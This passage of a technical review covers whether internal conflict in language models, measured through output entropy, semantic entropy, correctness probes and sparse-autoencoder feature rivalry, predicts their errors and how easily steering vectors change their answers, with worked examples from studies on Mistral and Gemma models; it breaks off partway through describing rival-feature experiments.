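# Internal conflict in language models as a predictor of errors and of steerability

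## What internal conflict is and how it is measured

A language model answers a question by computing a series of numerical vectors, called activations, and turning the last of them into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Internal conflict is the state in which those activations support two or more incompatible answers, sources or concepts at once. It can show up as different answers to the same question. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, which letter of the alphabet appears in none of the names of the 50 American states. They sampled 30 answers from the model's probabilities. Fifteen were Q, which is correct, and fifteen were X, which is wrong because it appears in "Texas".

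Two claims about internal conflict matter in practice. The first is that conflict predicts errors. A model divided between answers should be wrong more often, so measuring conflict could flag unreliable answers before anyone checks them. The second is that conflict makes a model harder to steer, where steering means changing its behaviour by adding one fixed direction to its activations. If two answers each have support, strengthening one may not weaken the other, and a direction that resolves the conflict on one question may not resolve it on another.

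Both claims are plausible, but each faces an objection. A model can give the same wrong answer almost every time. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000, the same Mistral model answered Caerleon 29 times out of 30 and Blaenavon, the right answer, once. And a model split evenly between two answers might be the easiest to steer, since a small push should change its answer. The strength of each objection depends on how one defines and measures conflict and steering.

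### From activations to an answer

Most of today's language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream, the channel through which those layers pass information to one another. At each token position, the residual stream is a single vector. It starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector that stands for that token), and each layer reads from it and adds its output back, so at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, so the same vector can hold support for two incompatible answers, in different directions.

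After the last layer the model multiplies this vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one number per token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax confidence is the probability of the top token or answer option. The margin is the gap between the top two candidates in either logits or probability, which give different values. Researchers usually measure both confidence and margin at the last token of the prompt, as *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) does.

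The logit margin between two tokens equals ln(p₁/p₂), because the softmax denominator cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) also describes the margin geometrically, as the projection of the residual stream onto the difference between the two tokens' columns in the unembedding matrix. A tie between Q and X means that this projection is zero. At the very end of the network, a push along this single direction is therefore enough to break a tie between two known tokens. Steering is usually applied much earlier, though, so its effect must pass through many nonlinear layers before it reaches the answer.

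### Features, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to be active for one recognisable concept. Finding such directions is hard, because the model does not label them and a single activation vector mixes many of them together. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to take the mixture apart. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and several of the experiments on conflict rely on it. An SAE encodes an activation vector x and then decodes it again:

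f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned offsets. The list f has one entry per feature and is much longer than x. In Gemma-2-2B, x has 2,304 entries and f typically has 16,384. The function σ sets every entry below a threshold to zero, so only a few remain active. Each column of D is one feature's direction, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, each weighted by its entry in f. Training penalises the squared distance between x and x̂ and the number of non-zero entries in f. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" and reserve "feature" for the concepts the model may use, because the two may not coincide. Other studies mostly use "feature" for both.

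A steering vector is a fixed direction that the experimenter adds to the activations while the model generates text. The usual recipe is a difference of means. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026), for instance, averages a model's hidden states over tokens where it follows an image, averages them again over tokens where it follows its prior knowledge, and subtracts:

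v = mean(target) − mean(reference)

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, rescale such a vector to unit length, w, and replace each hidden state h with h + a‖h‖w. At a strength a of 0.1, the added vector is one tenth as long as the hidden state. The direction w is the same for every prompt. It captures an average contrast, so the contrast on some prompts may point in a different direction.

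### Three things called conflict

In the narrowest sense, internal conflict is between two answers that training has stored in the model's weights. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, created such conflicts deliberately. They generated biographies of 2,000 invented people, gave half of them a second biography that differed only in the university or the employer, and trained four small models further on the result. A prompt such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of" then has two learned continuations, and the experimenters know both. Nobody has a list of the conflicting answers that an ordinary model has learned. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) describes one substitute, which is to rephrase a question several times and see whether the answer changes.

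Conflict can also occur between sources of information. A document in the prompt may contradict what the model remembers, two retrieved documents may contradict each other, or a picture may show something that the model's prior knowledge makes unlikely. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) follows a 2024 classification by Xu and colleagues, which separates "context-memory" and "inter-context" conflict from the "intra-memory" kind that Pham and colleagues planted. When sources conflict, the contradiction lies in the input, where the experimenter can control it. A model can receive contradictory information and still show almost no hesitation in its output, for example by following the document with probability 0.99.

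Harshavardhan (2026), in *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, uses a more abstract definition. Two SAE features are rivals if their activations correlate negatively across prompts, so that one tends to be weak when the other is strong. With this definition, researchers do not have to name the competing answers in advance, but the correlation describes a set of prompts rather than any single prompt. Features for different subjects, such as French grammar and computer code, will also correlate negatively, even if they are never active together. Harshavardhan suggests that rival features suppress one another when the model is uncertain. We would expect a negative correlation in that case, but correlation alone cannot distinguish suppression from a change of subject between prompts.

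### A two-way contest and scattered guessing

Most measurements of uncertainty start from the output probabilities rather than from the activations. The standard one is entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread over the possible answers:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy (H) is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when one answer has all the probability, and ln n when n answers are equally likely. Its exponential, exp(H), is the effective number of answers, meaning the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy. Three invented distributions show how the measures behave.

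| Probabilities of the answers | Softmax confidence | Margin (probability) | Entropy (nats) | Effective answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.78 | 2.2 |
| twenty answers at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 3.00 | 20 |

For the first row the sum is 0.94 × 0.062 + 2 × 0.03 × 3.507, or about 0.27, which is low because the model strongly favors one answer. In the second row the probability is split between two answers, and in the third it is spread over twenty. The margin is zero in both cases, so it does not distinguish them. *HARP* (2024), a study of hesitation at single tokens, also favors entropy, because a measure based only on the two highest probabilities may miss subtler forms of hesitation.

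Entropy has the opposite weakness. Suppose one answer has probability 0.85 and ten others have 0.015 each. The entropy is 0.77 nats, almost the same as for the even contest in the table, although no other answer is nearly as probable as the first. Recognising a two-way contest therefore requires both a small margin and an effective number close to two.

Mistral's actual answers follow a similar pattern. The 29-to-1 split on the Welsh town has an entropy of about 0.15 nats, and the even split between Q and X on the missing letter has 0.69, which equals two effective answers. When Orgad and colleagues asked who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, the model gave 22 different attributions. Excluding three samples without an answer, the entropy is 2.99 nats, or about 20 effective answers. Only one sample named the real author, Frederick Forsyth. Orgad and colleagues therefore separate "two competing"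 answers (a right and a wrong one, each appearing at least five times in 30 samples, with counts no more than five apart) from "many answers" (more than ten different ones). The distinction matters for any remedy because half of the samples for the missing letter were already correct, while those for the novel offered almost no correct answer to choose.

Entropy values from different studies are often not comparable, because the studies spread the probability over different sets of answers. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, use the four options of a multiple-choice question, so their entropy cannot exceed ln 4, about 1.39 nats. Sadeghi and Becker use the whole vocabulary at the first token of the answer. Harshavardhan counts the first words of 20 sampled answers and divides the entropy by ln 20 to get a value between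 0 and 1. An even split between two words then scores only 0.23, and Harshavardhan classes any question below 0.5 as unambiguous. Such a cutoff detects scattered guessing but misses an even split between two answers. Semantic entropy first groups the samples that mean the same thing, so that paraphrases don't count as separate answers.

### Scoring a prediction of errors

To test whether a conflict score predicts errors, researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two correct answers have softmax confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.2. The correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible correct-wrong pairs, so the AUROC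 is 0.75. For entropy, where a high value should signal an error, researchers first reverse the sign. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged. It can therefore be used for probabilities, entropies and the outputs of correctness probes, which are linear classifiers trained on hidden states to predict whether an answer is right.

An overall figure can fail to show which errors a score catches. Sadeghi and Becker sort wrong answers by how consistently the model repeats them. They compare the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token with five random samples. If all six answers are wrong, the error is uncertain when the first answer recurs in at most two samples and confident when it recurs in at least four. Output entropy has a fair chance of flagging uncertain errors, but it would rank Caerleon, at 29 out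 of 30, among the model's safest answers.

### Two meanings of "steerable"

Steering experiments also differ in what they count. The flip rate, which Harshavardhan reports, is the share of prompts on which steering changes the output in any way, so a reworded version of the same answer can count as a flip. A flip rate therefore means little without comparison to the rate for a random direction of the same size. Targeted success is the share of prompts on which steering produces the intended output. Pham and colleagues measure this with their "steering success rate", which counts a flip only if the model moves from one planted fact to the other, chosen in advance. If steering changes 40 answers out of 100 but yields the intended answer in 10 of them, the flip rate is 40% and targeted success is 10%.

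The distributions in the table suggest when the two will differ. In the first row, a push at the output has to raise the runner-up by more than 3.4 logits relative to the leader before the top answer changes. In the other two rows, almost any push is enough. But in a two-way contest the new answer will nearly always be the one rival, whereas among twenty equal guesses an arbitrary push could promote any of the other nineteen. We should therefore expect an undecided model to have a high flip rate, but that rate is weak evidence of whether the experimenter can choose the model's new answer.

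The intended output is also not always the true one. The people in Pham and colleagues' biographies are fictional, so neither university is correct. Sadeghi and Becker steer their models toward "unknown", mainly to make them abstain, and separately count how often a wrong answer becomes a right one. This seldom happens, and they interpret the few cases as "small pushes on answers that were nearly tied", not as the retrieval of a fact.

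## Token probabilities, semantic entropy and correctness probes

Three established measures already predict a language model's errors to some degree, so a conflict score has to predict errors better than they do or improve predictions when combined with them. Token probabilities require almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates them in the forward pass (one run through its layers) that produces each token. Semantic entropy requires about ten sampled answers per question and a second model to compare their meanings. A correctness probe needs only one answer at the time of use, but someone must first label many of the model's answers as right or wrong. The probe also requires access to the model's activations, so it can't be used on models that a company offers only through an interface.

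### Token probabilities

If the answer is a single letter or token, its softmax confidence is a ready-made score. Longer answers need a rule for combining tokens. The probability of a whole answer s to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

p(s | x) = Πᵢ p(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x)

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, each below 1, so every extra token lowers it. If every token has probability 0.9, a two-token answer naming Hartford as the capital of Connecticut scores 0.81, while an eight-token sentence giving the same answer scores 0.43. The usual correction, length normalisation, averages the log-probabilities instead of adding them, which gives both answers 0.9 per token. This assumes that uncertainty doesn't depend on length, as Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty*, but sometimes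 it does.

Averaging token probabilities can also hide uncertainty about the token that determines whether an answer is correct. If seven routine tokens each have probability 0.99 and the name of a city has 0.3, the geometric mean is still 0.85. Orgad and colleagues avoided this by scoring only the "exact answer tokens", those that would change whether the answer is correct if they were altered. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the average over all of Mistral-7B-Instruct's output tokens had an AUROC of 0.60, while the lowest score among the exact answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.75. But on Winobias, which tests how a model resolves pronouns, the same change lowered the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.53.

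Answer length can distort both an uncertainty score and the evaluation of that score. Many studies label an answer correct if it overlaps enough with a reference answer, often measured by ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of words the two share. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) reports that ROUGE-L favors short answers. Sequence probability does too, and this shared bias can make it look better at predicting correctness than it is. Kuhn and colleagues used ROUGE-L labels in their main experiments, though they found similar results with exact matching. To correct the score, *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) proposes fitting its trend against answer length and removing that trend. In tasks where longer answers really are worse, the method needs quality labels to estimate how much worse.

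Wording is a harder problem, because a model certain of a fact still divides its probability between the different token sequences that express it, such as "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France". The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives this as the main reason methods designed for fixed categories don't carry over to generated text.

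### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to separate uncertainty about meaning from uncertainty about wording. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) refined the method and tested it more widely.

The model first answers the same question several times, usually ten, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. A second model then compares the answers in pairs, each together with the question, and judges whether one entails the other, meaning that if one is true the other must be true as well. Two answers go into the same group only if entailment holds in both directions. Because sameness of meaning is transitive, the algorithm needs to compare a new answer with only one member of each existing group. Finally, the probabilities of the answers in each group c are added up, and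 the entropy formula is applied to the groups:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), over the answers s in group c

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), over the groups c

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Ordinary entropy is 0.94 nats. Merging the first two answers, which mean the same thing, reduces the entropy to 0.33.

Farquhar and colleagues also use a discrete version, which ignores the token probabilities and takes the share of samples in each group. It works on models that reveal only their text. Suppose ten samples about Connecticut's capital are all worded differently, but six mean Hartford, three mean New Haven and one means Bridgeport:

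| Meaning | Samples | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| New Haven | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Bridgeport | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

Because all ten samples are worded differently, treating each wording as a separate answer would give an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. Grouping the samples by meaning lowers the entropy to 0.90 nats, equivalent to about 2.5 equally likely answers.

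The entropy depends on how the answers are grouped. If two of the six Hartford answers add that the city lies on the Connecticut River, they entail the shorter answers, but not the reverse. The group then splits into four and two, and the entropy rises to 1.28 nats, although the answers name the same capitals as before. Farquhar and colleagues report that a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the method counted these as different answers.

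In the original experiments, with the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, semantic entropy predicted correctness on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.83. Counting the distinct meanings among ten samples gave 0.79. The model produced an average of 1.9 distinct meanings for questions it answered correctly and 3.9 for those it got wrong. Farquhar and colleagues later tested 30 combinations of six models and five datasets. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of length-normalised sequence probabilities and 0.698 for P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when shown its own answer. A correctness probe on the final hidden state averaged 0.687, but later work found that other hidden states work much better, so this result is weak evidence about probes in general.

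Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. They say explicitly that their method does not help with consistent errors learned from the training data. In their example, a model asked for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. This is an uncertain error, and it is also a two-way contest if the model alternates between just those two answers.

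Semantic entropy did worse than a much simpler measure in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026), which compared six measures using the prediction rejection ratio. This ratio is 0 if discarding the most uncertain answers first is no better than discarding at random, and 1 if it removes every error first. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.641, while the highest sequence probability among the samples scored 0.738. On AmbigQA, a set of real search questions of which more than half are ambiguous, the scores were 0.421 and 0.483. CoCoA, a newer measure that combines the probability of the main answer with its dissimilarity to the samples, did better than both on both datasets, and combining all six measures did best.

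*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared each answer with three further samples on 100 TriviaQA questions. Agreement between the answer and the samples predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790 for two model families. Asking the models to state a confidence along with the answer gave 0.956 and 0.937. These figures are imprecise because one model made only nine errors and the other eight. But in six of the 17 errors, all three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer, so no measure based on disagreement among those samples could have flagged them.

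### Questions with more than one right answer

A model's answers may also vary because the question is ambiguous. "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" could refer to an anagram or to dyslexia, and AmbigQA accepts both. A model that alternates between them has high semantic entropy even though it is right every time. This case is awkward for a conflict score because both answers really do have support.

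Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that the error rate rises with semantic entropy on clear questions, but is similar at low and high entropy on highly ambiguous ones. They therefore trained a classifier to estimate how ambiguous a question is, and passed that estimate to the network that predicts errors. One version uses separate sub-networks for ambiguous and clear questions, and another adjusts the error score in proportion to the estimated ambiguity. For example, a model asked how many levels Pac-Man has could reasonably say 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. The predicted risk of error for this question was 73.8% using semantic entropy alone, and almost zero with the ambiguity estimate added.

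For Qwen3-14B, routing questions by estimated ambiguity raised the rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. Ambiguity probably does not explain all of this gain, because the ratios were only 0.471 and 0.673 when the researchers replaced the estimates with the actual ambiguity labels. On TriviaQA, the ratio for another measure, based on repeated prompting, rose from 0.204 to 0.568 with the estimates but fell to 0.196 with the labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate carries more information than a yes-or-no label. The classifier may also have partly learned to recognise errors directly. In addition, the TriviaQA labels came from a language model and contain mistakes, and for both datasets the researchers tuned their settings on the same questions they used to report results.

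The distribution of a model's answers is a poor guide to whether a question is ambiguous. On AmbigQA with Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy and the effective number of answers each separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 0.54, and the probability gap between the two most common meanings did no better. A classifier using the hidden state at layer 15 reached 0.73. Two strong answers in the output therefore do not show whether one of them must be wrong, although the activations contain some evidence of this. That evidence may not carry over to other data, since the same kind of classifier reached only 0.56 on TriviaQA.

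### How a correctness probe is trained

To train a correctness probe, a researcher has the model answer many questions, labels each answer right or wrong, and records the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token. A linear probe then estimates

p(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u·h + k)))

Training adjusts the vector u and the number k until the estimates fit the labels as well as possible. The probe is thus a single direction in activation space, like a steering vector, but it reads the activations without changing them. Researchers normally choose the layer using a separate validation set and report results on held-out questions.

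A correctness probe's performance depends heavily on which token it reads. On Mistral-7B-Instruct's TriviaQA answers, Orgad and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.76 at the last token of the question, 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the exact answer token. The best token-probability score in the same comparison reached 0.75. On arithmetic problems the gap between the exact-answer probe and the best token-probability score was wider, 0.92 against 0.71. Finding the answer tokens takes an extra step, which Orgad and colleagues did with another language model.

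A probe applied at the end of the question runs before the model has written anything, so it gives the same score to every answer the model might sample. It can therefore only estimate how likely the model is to succeed on that question. Such estimates can be good. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe on the last prompt token predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether a model's code would pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.657.

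Orgad and colleagues got their best results from the middle and later layers. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers, where guessing would succeed 28% of the time. At layer 8, the probe succeeded 40% of the time on the first run through the layers, 56% on the second and 63% on the third. At least at layers 16 and 24, a probe trained on the fourth run worked about as well on the first run as a probe trained on the first run. The simplest explanation is that the relevant direction is present from the start and its signal grows stronger with more computation.

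### Transfer to new questions

A probe is most useful if it works on questions unlike those it was trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance. But when they subtracted the AUROC of the best token-probability score, little advantage remained, except between tasks that call on similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They concluded that a model has several skill-specific signals of correctness rather than a universal one.

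In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to the labels. If short answers are right more often in the training data, a probe can learn to detect short answers instead of correct ones. To prevent this, they append the word "True" or "False" to each answer and train the probe to predict whether the appended word is accurate. Both right and wrong answers appear with "True" as often as with "False", so answer length alone doesn't predict whether the appended word is accurate.

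The new and conventional probes were trained on TriviaQA with three models of two to three billion parameters, then tested on two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA. The new probes beat the conventional ones in five of six comparisons. For Gemma-2-2B-it, they raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.74 on HaluEval and from 0.54 to 0.65 on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. On TriviaQA itself, the conventional probes did better for two of the three models, as one would expect if they had relied on quirks of that dataset.

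The new labels do not remove every shortcut, because these probes were small non-linear networks, which can combine two cues. If short answers are usually right, "short and followed by True" still predicts that the appended word is accurate. A linear probe cannot combine the cues unless the model's activations already do. This difference may explain part of the 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC advantage that Bhandari and colleagues found for non-linear probes on TriviaQA. The two kinds of probe also use activations from different tokens, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels.

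A probe can perform well on its own and still add little information beyond what the output provides. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built an unusually strong baseline from the prompt, the text and form of the answer, the token scores and the agreement among samples, then measured how much a hidden-state probe added. In one task the models had to recall identifiers from cybersecurity catalogues, and an error meant producing an identifier that does not exist. The probe raised AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.004 for Llama-3.1-8B. There was hardly any room for improvement, since the identifier alone was enough for an AUROC of 0.983 with Qwen. On multiple-choice questions the gains were larger, at 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, even though the probes were less accurate on their own. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline also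 included the model's full response. Li and colleagues therefore advise against judging hidden states by their standalone scores, and the same advice applies to conflict scores.

### Difficulty, consistency or truth

A probe that predicts errors might be detecting how hard the question is, how consistently the model would repeat its answer, or whether the answer is true. These are often correlated, so an AUROC computed over many questions does not show which of them the probe detects.

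Kirin tested difficulty directly, using synthetic logic problems that each give a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. An earlier version read the hidden states just before the final answer line, but in 56% of the answers checked, the model had already stated the correct conclusion by then. The new version reads only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only if they do not yet state an answer. The two baselines were token confidence (the log-probabilities of those tokens) alone, and token confidence combined with six features of the question, such as its length and the number of reasoning steps it needs.

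| Questions | Baseline | AUROC of baseline | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set (599) | Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 |
| Second set (1,164) | Token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 |
| Second set (1,164) | Token confidence and question facts | 0.681 | 0.683 |

Six facts about the question predict errors as well as the probe does, though the probe looks impressive compared with token confidence. Combining the probe, token confidence and these facts gave 0.734, which is 0.053 higher than the baseline that includes the facts (95% interval for the increase: −0.006 to 0.109). That baseline has a somewhat unfair advantage, because one of the six facts is which option is correct, which nobody would know for a new question.

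Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question removes difficulty as an explanation. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. It therefore detected something besides difficulty, though it is less clear what. In most pairs the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner, and the probe did better on those pairs. In a larger set of 237 pairs, it was right in 76% of the cases where the wrong answer concluded sooner and in 52% of the rest. The probe may have detected that the model was about to answer too early. A simple classifier given only the words of the same 48 tokens did equally well, ranking 75% of the 73 pairs correctly. The probe was right in 53% of pairs on grade-school mathematics and in 57% on a related model, and neither result is distinguishable from chance.

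Stronger evidence that probes detect consistency comes from Orgad and colleagues, who sorted TriviaQA questions by the pattern of 30 sampled answers and trained probes to recognise each pattern from the hidden states of a single answer. Across four models, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with many different answers, but only 0.61 to 0.68 for questions with two competing answers and 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the same wrong answer made up at least half of the samples. The probes thus detected scattered guessing much better than competition between a right and a wrong answer, which is what conflict scores are meant to detect.

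Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, put the question to a more direct test. They trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. The training adjusted small add-on weights inside each model as well as a linear probe at the end, so it could find signals that an ordinary probe would miss. Accuracy here means the probability that the original model gives to the correct option. Consistency is one minus the entropy over the options, divided by its maximum:

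consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 in any case, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

Before training, the models' verbal confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, their predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics left out of training. On science and medicine, however, the predictions followed the consistency of the models' answers more closely than their accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, so its predictions were far too high on confident errors, the many questions where it reliably chose the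 same wrong option and its true accuracy was near zero.

In arithmetic, by contrast, the predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues attribute this to distance from the training data, because the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while a medical topic such as ophthalmology was absent from training. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions again tracked consistency more closely than accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the distance from the training questions grew.

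Yax and colleagues also moved the probe to the middle of the network, where it still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. The probe was therefore probably not just copying the answer probabilities, which the model computes only at the end. They suggest that a false statement learned firmly from the training text may leave the same internal signal as a true one, in which case no general-purpose method of reading the activations could distinguish the two. Their experiments cover small models answering without written reasoning, so this remains a conjecture for larger ones.

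Probes can sometimes do better than consistency. Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. In some cases where the right answer was in the minority, or about as common as a wrong one, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over baselines that included choosing the most frequent answer. But they had trained the probe on the same kind of question, where Yax and colleagues would also expect a signal of accuracy.

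In the other result, from Kirin, the probe still separated right from wrong among logic answers that agreed with every other usable sample. Its AUROC was 0.69, though only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong. This was not enough to improve decisions about which answers to accept once all four samples were finished and a baseline could use their agreement, along with length, token confidence and facts about the question. The probe's remaining advantage is that it gives its estimate after 48 tokens of a single answer.

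## Rival features in Gemma-2-2B

Harshavardhan expects a confident model to activate one dominant cluster of features and an uncertain model to activate several competing clusters. If so, rivals, which are pairs of SAE features whose activations correlate negatively across prompts, should be more common on questions the model is uncertain about. Three experiments from May 2026 tested whether rivals are more common on those questions, whether pushing the model from one rival toward the other changes its output, and whether a rivalry score predicts errors.

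All three used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model with 26 layers, and Gemma Scope SAEs for every second layer from 0 to 24. About 71 features of each SAE are active on a typical token. Google trained these SAEs on the base model, before instruction tuning, but the mismatch probably matters little. Lieberum and colleagues found that splicing base-model SAEs into the instruction-tuned version of the larger Gemma 2 9B harmed its predictions only slightly more than splicing in SAEs trained on that version.

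### Sorting questions by entropy

The questions came from PopQA, a dataset that Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. It has about 14,000 questions covering 16 relations, such as a film's director or a country's capital, and each relation has one fixed wording ("Who was the director of …?"). Harshavardhan scored 2,000 of these questions by first-word entropy divided by ln 20. The "ambiguous" group is 200 questions that scored above 0.7, and the "unambiguous" group is 200 that scored below 0.5. These names describe the model's answers, not the questions, so "high-entropy" and "low-entropy" are clearer.

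A normalised score h corresponds to 20ʰ effective answers. If the 20 samples divide evenly among several first words, the scores are:

| Different first words | Samples of each | Score | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | Low-entropy |
| 2 | 10 | 0.23 | Low-entropy |
| 4 | 5 | 0.46 | Low-entropy |
| 5 | 4 | 0.54 | Neither |
| 10 | 2 | 0.77 | High-entropy |
| 20 | 1 | 1.00 | High-entropy |

Even a four-way tie therefore counts as unambiguous. A question needs more than 20^0.7, or about eight, effective answers to enter the high-entropy group. The experiment compares questions on which the model's guesses are scattered with questions on which it is either certain or closely divided between a few answers. A two-way tie, which best fits the word "rivalry", is in the unambiguous group, which should show little rivalry.

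Entropy computed from first words alone can understate or overstate how much Gemma's answers disagree. Mallen and colleagues quote two GPT-3 answers about an actor's birthplace, one with a retrieved document in the prompt and one without. Both begin "Zijah Sokolović was born in", but one continues with Sarajevo and the other with Orahovac. If Gemma always restated the question this way, its first-word entropy would be zero even when its answers differed. Conversely, "Sarajevo" and "He was born in Sarajevo" count as different answers. Semantic entropy would avoid both errors.

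### Other differences between the groups

Harshavardhan drew both groups from one dataset to hold subject matter, question format and answer type constant. This improves on comparing two datasets, which can differ in many ways. But PopQA mixes 16 relations, and sorting by entropy partly sorts by relation. In Harshavardhan's description of the 2,000 questions, those about the capitals of major countries and who wrote famous books have entropy near zero, while those about who directed rare films and who composed little-known works have entropy between 0.9 and 1.0.

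One reason is that some relations have few plausible answers. Mallen and colleagues found that for such relations models often give the most common answer, such as red when asked for a color. A model that has no information about the subject will therefore tend to repeat the same color, which can put the question in the low-entropy group. Guesses about a film's director can vary across hundreds of names.

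Accuracy also varies between relations. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) includes results for Gemma-3-1B, a smaller and newer model from the same family. On Japanese prompts, the model correctly answered 74.6% of questions about people's native languages, but only 17.5% of questions about what a city is the capital of.

A different mix of relations can produce negative correlations without any conflict. Suppose feature A is active only on questions about directors and feature B only on questions about composers. Each is active on a share p of the prompts, always with strength 1. The product of the two is always zero, so their covariance is −p², and each has variance p(1 − p). Their correlation is

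r = −p² / [p(1 − p)] = −p / (1 − p)

r is −0.5 if each relation makes up a third of the prompts and −0.14 if each makes up an eighth. A group dominated by a few relations can therefore appear to have stronger rivalry than a group spread over many, even if the model has no internal conflict on any question. Harshavardhan does not report how many questions of each relation the two groups contain, so readers can't tell how much of the difference between the groups comes from their mix of relations.

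### Correlations at layers 0 and 12

In the first experiment, Harshavardhan recorded the activation of every feature at the last token of each prompt, dropped the features that were almost never active, and kept a subsample of 300. These form 44,850 pairs. For each pair, Harshavardhan computed the correlation between the two features' activations across the 200 prompts in a group. The group's rivalry score is the 5th percentile of these correlations, so 5% of pairs have a correlation more negative than the score.

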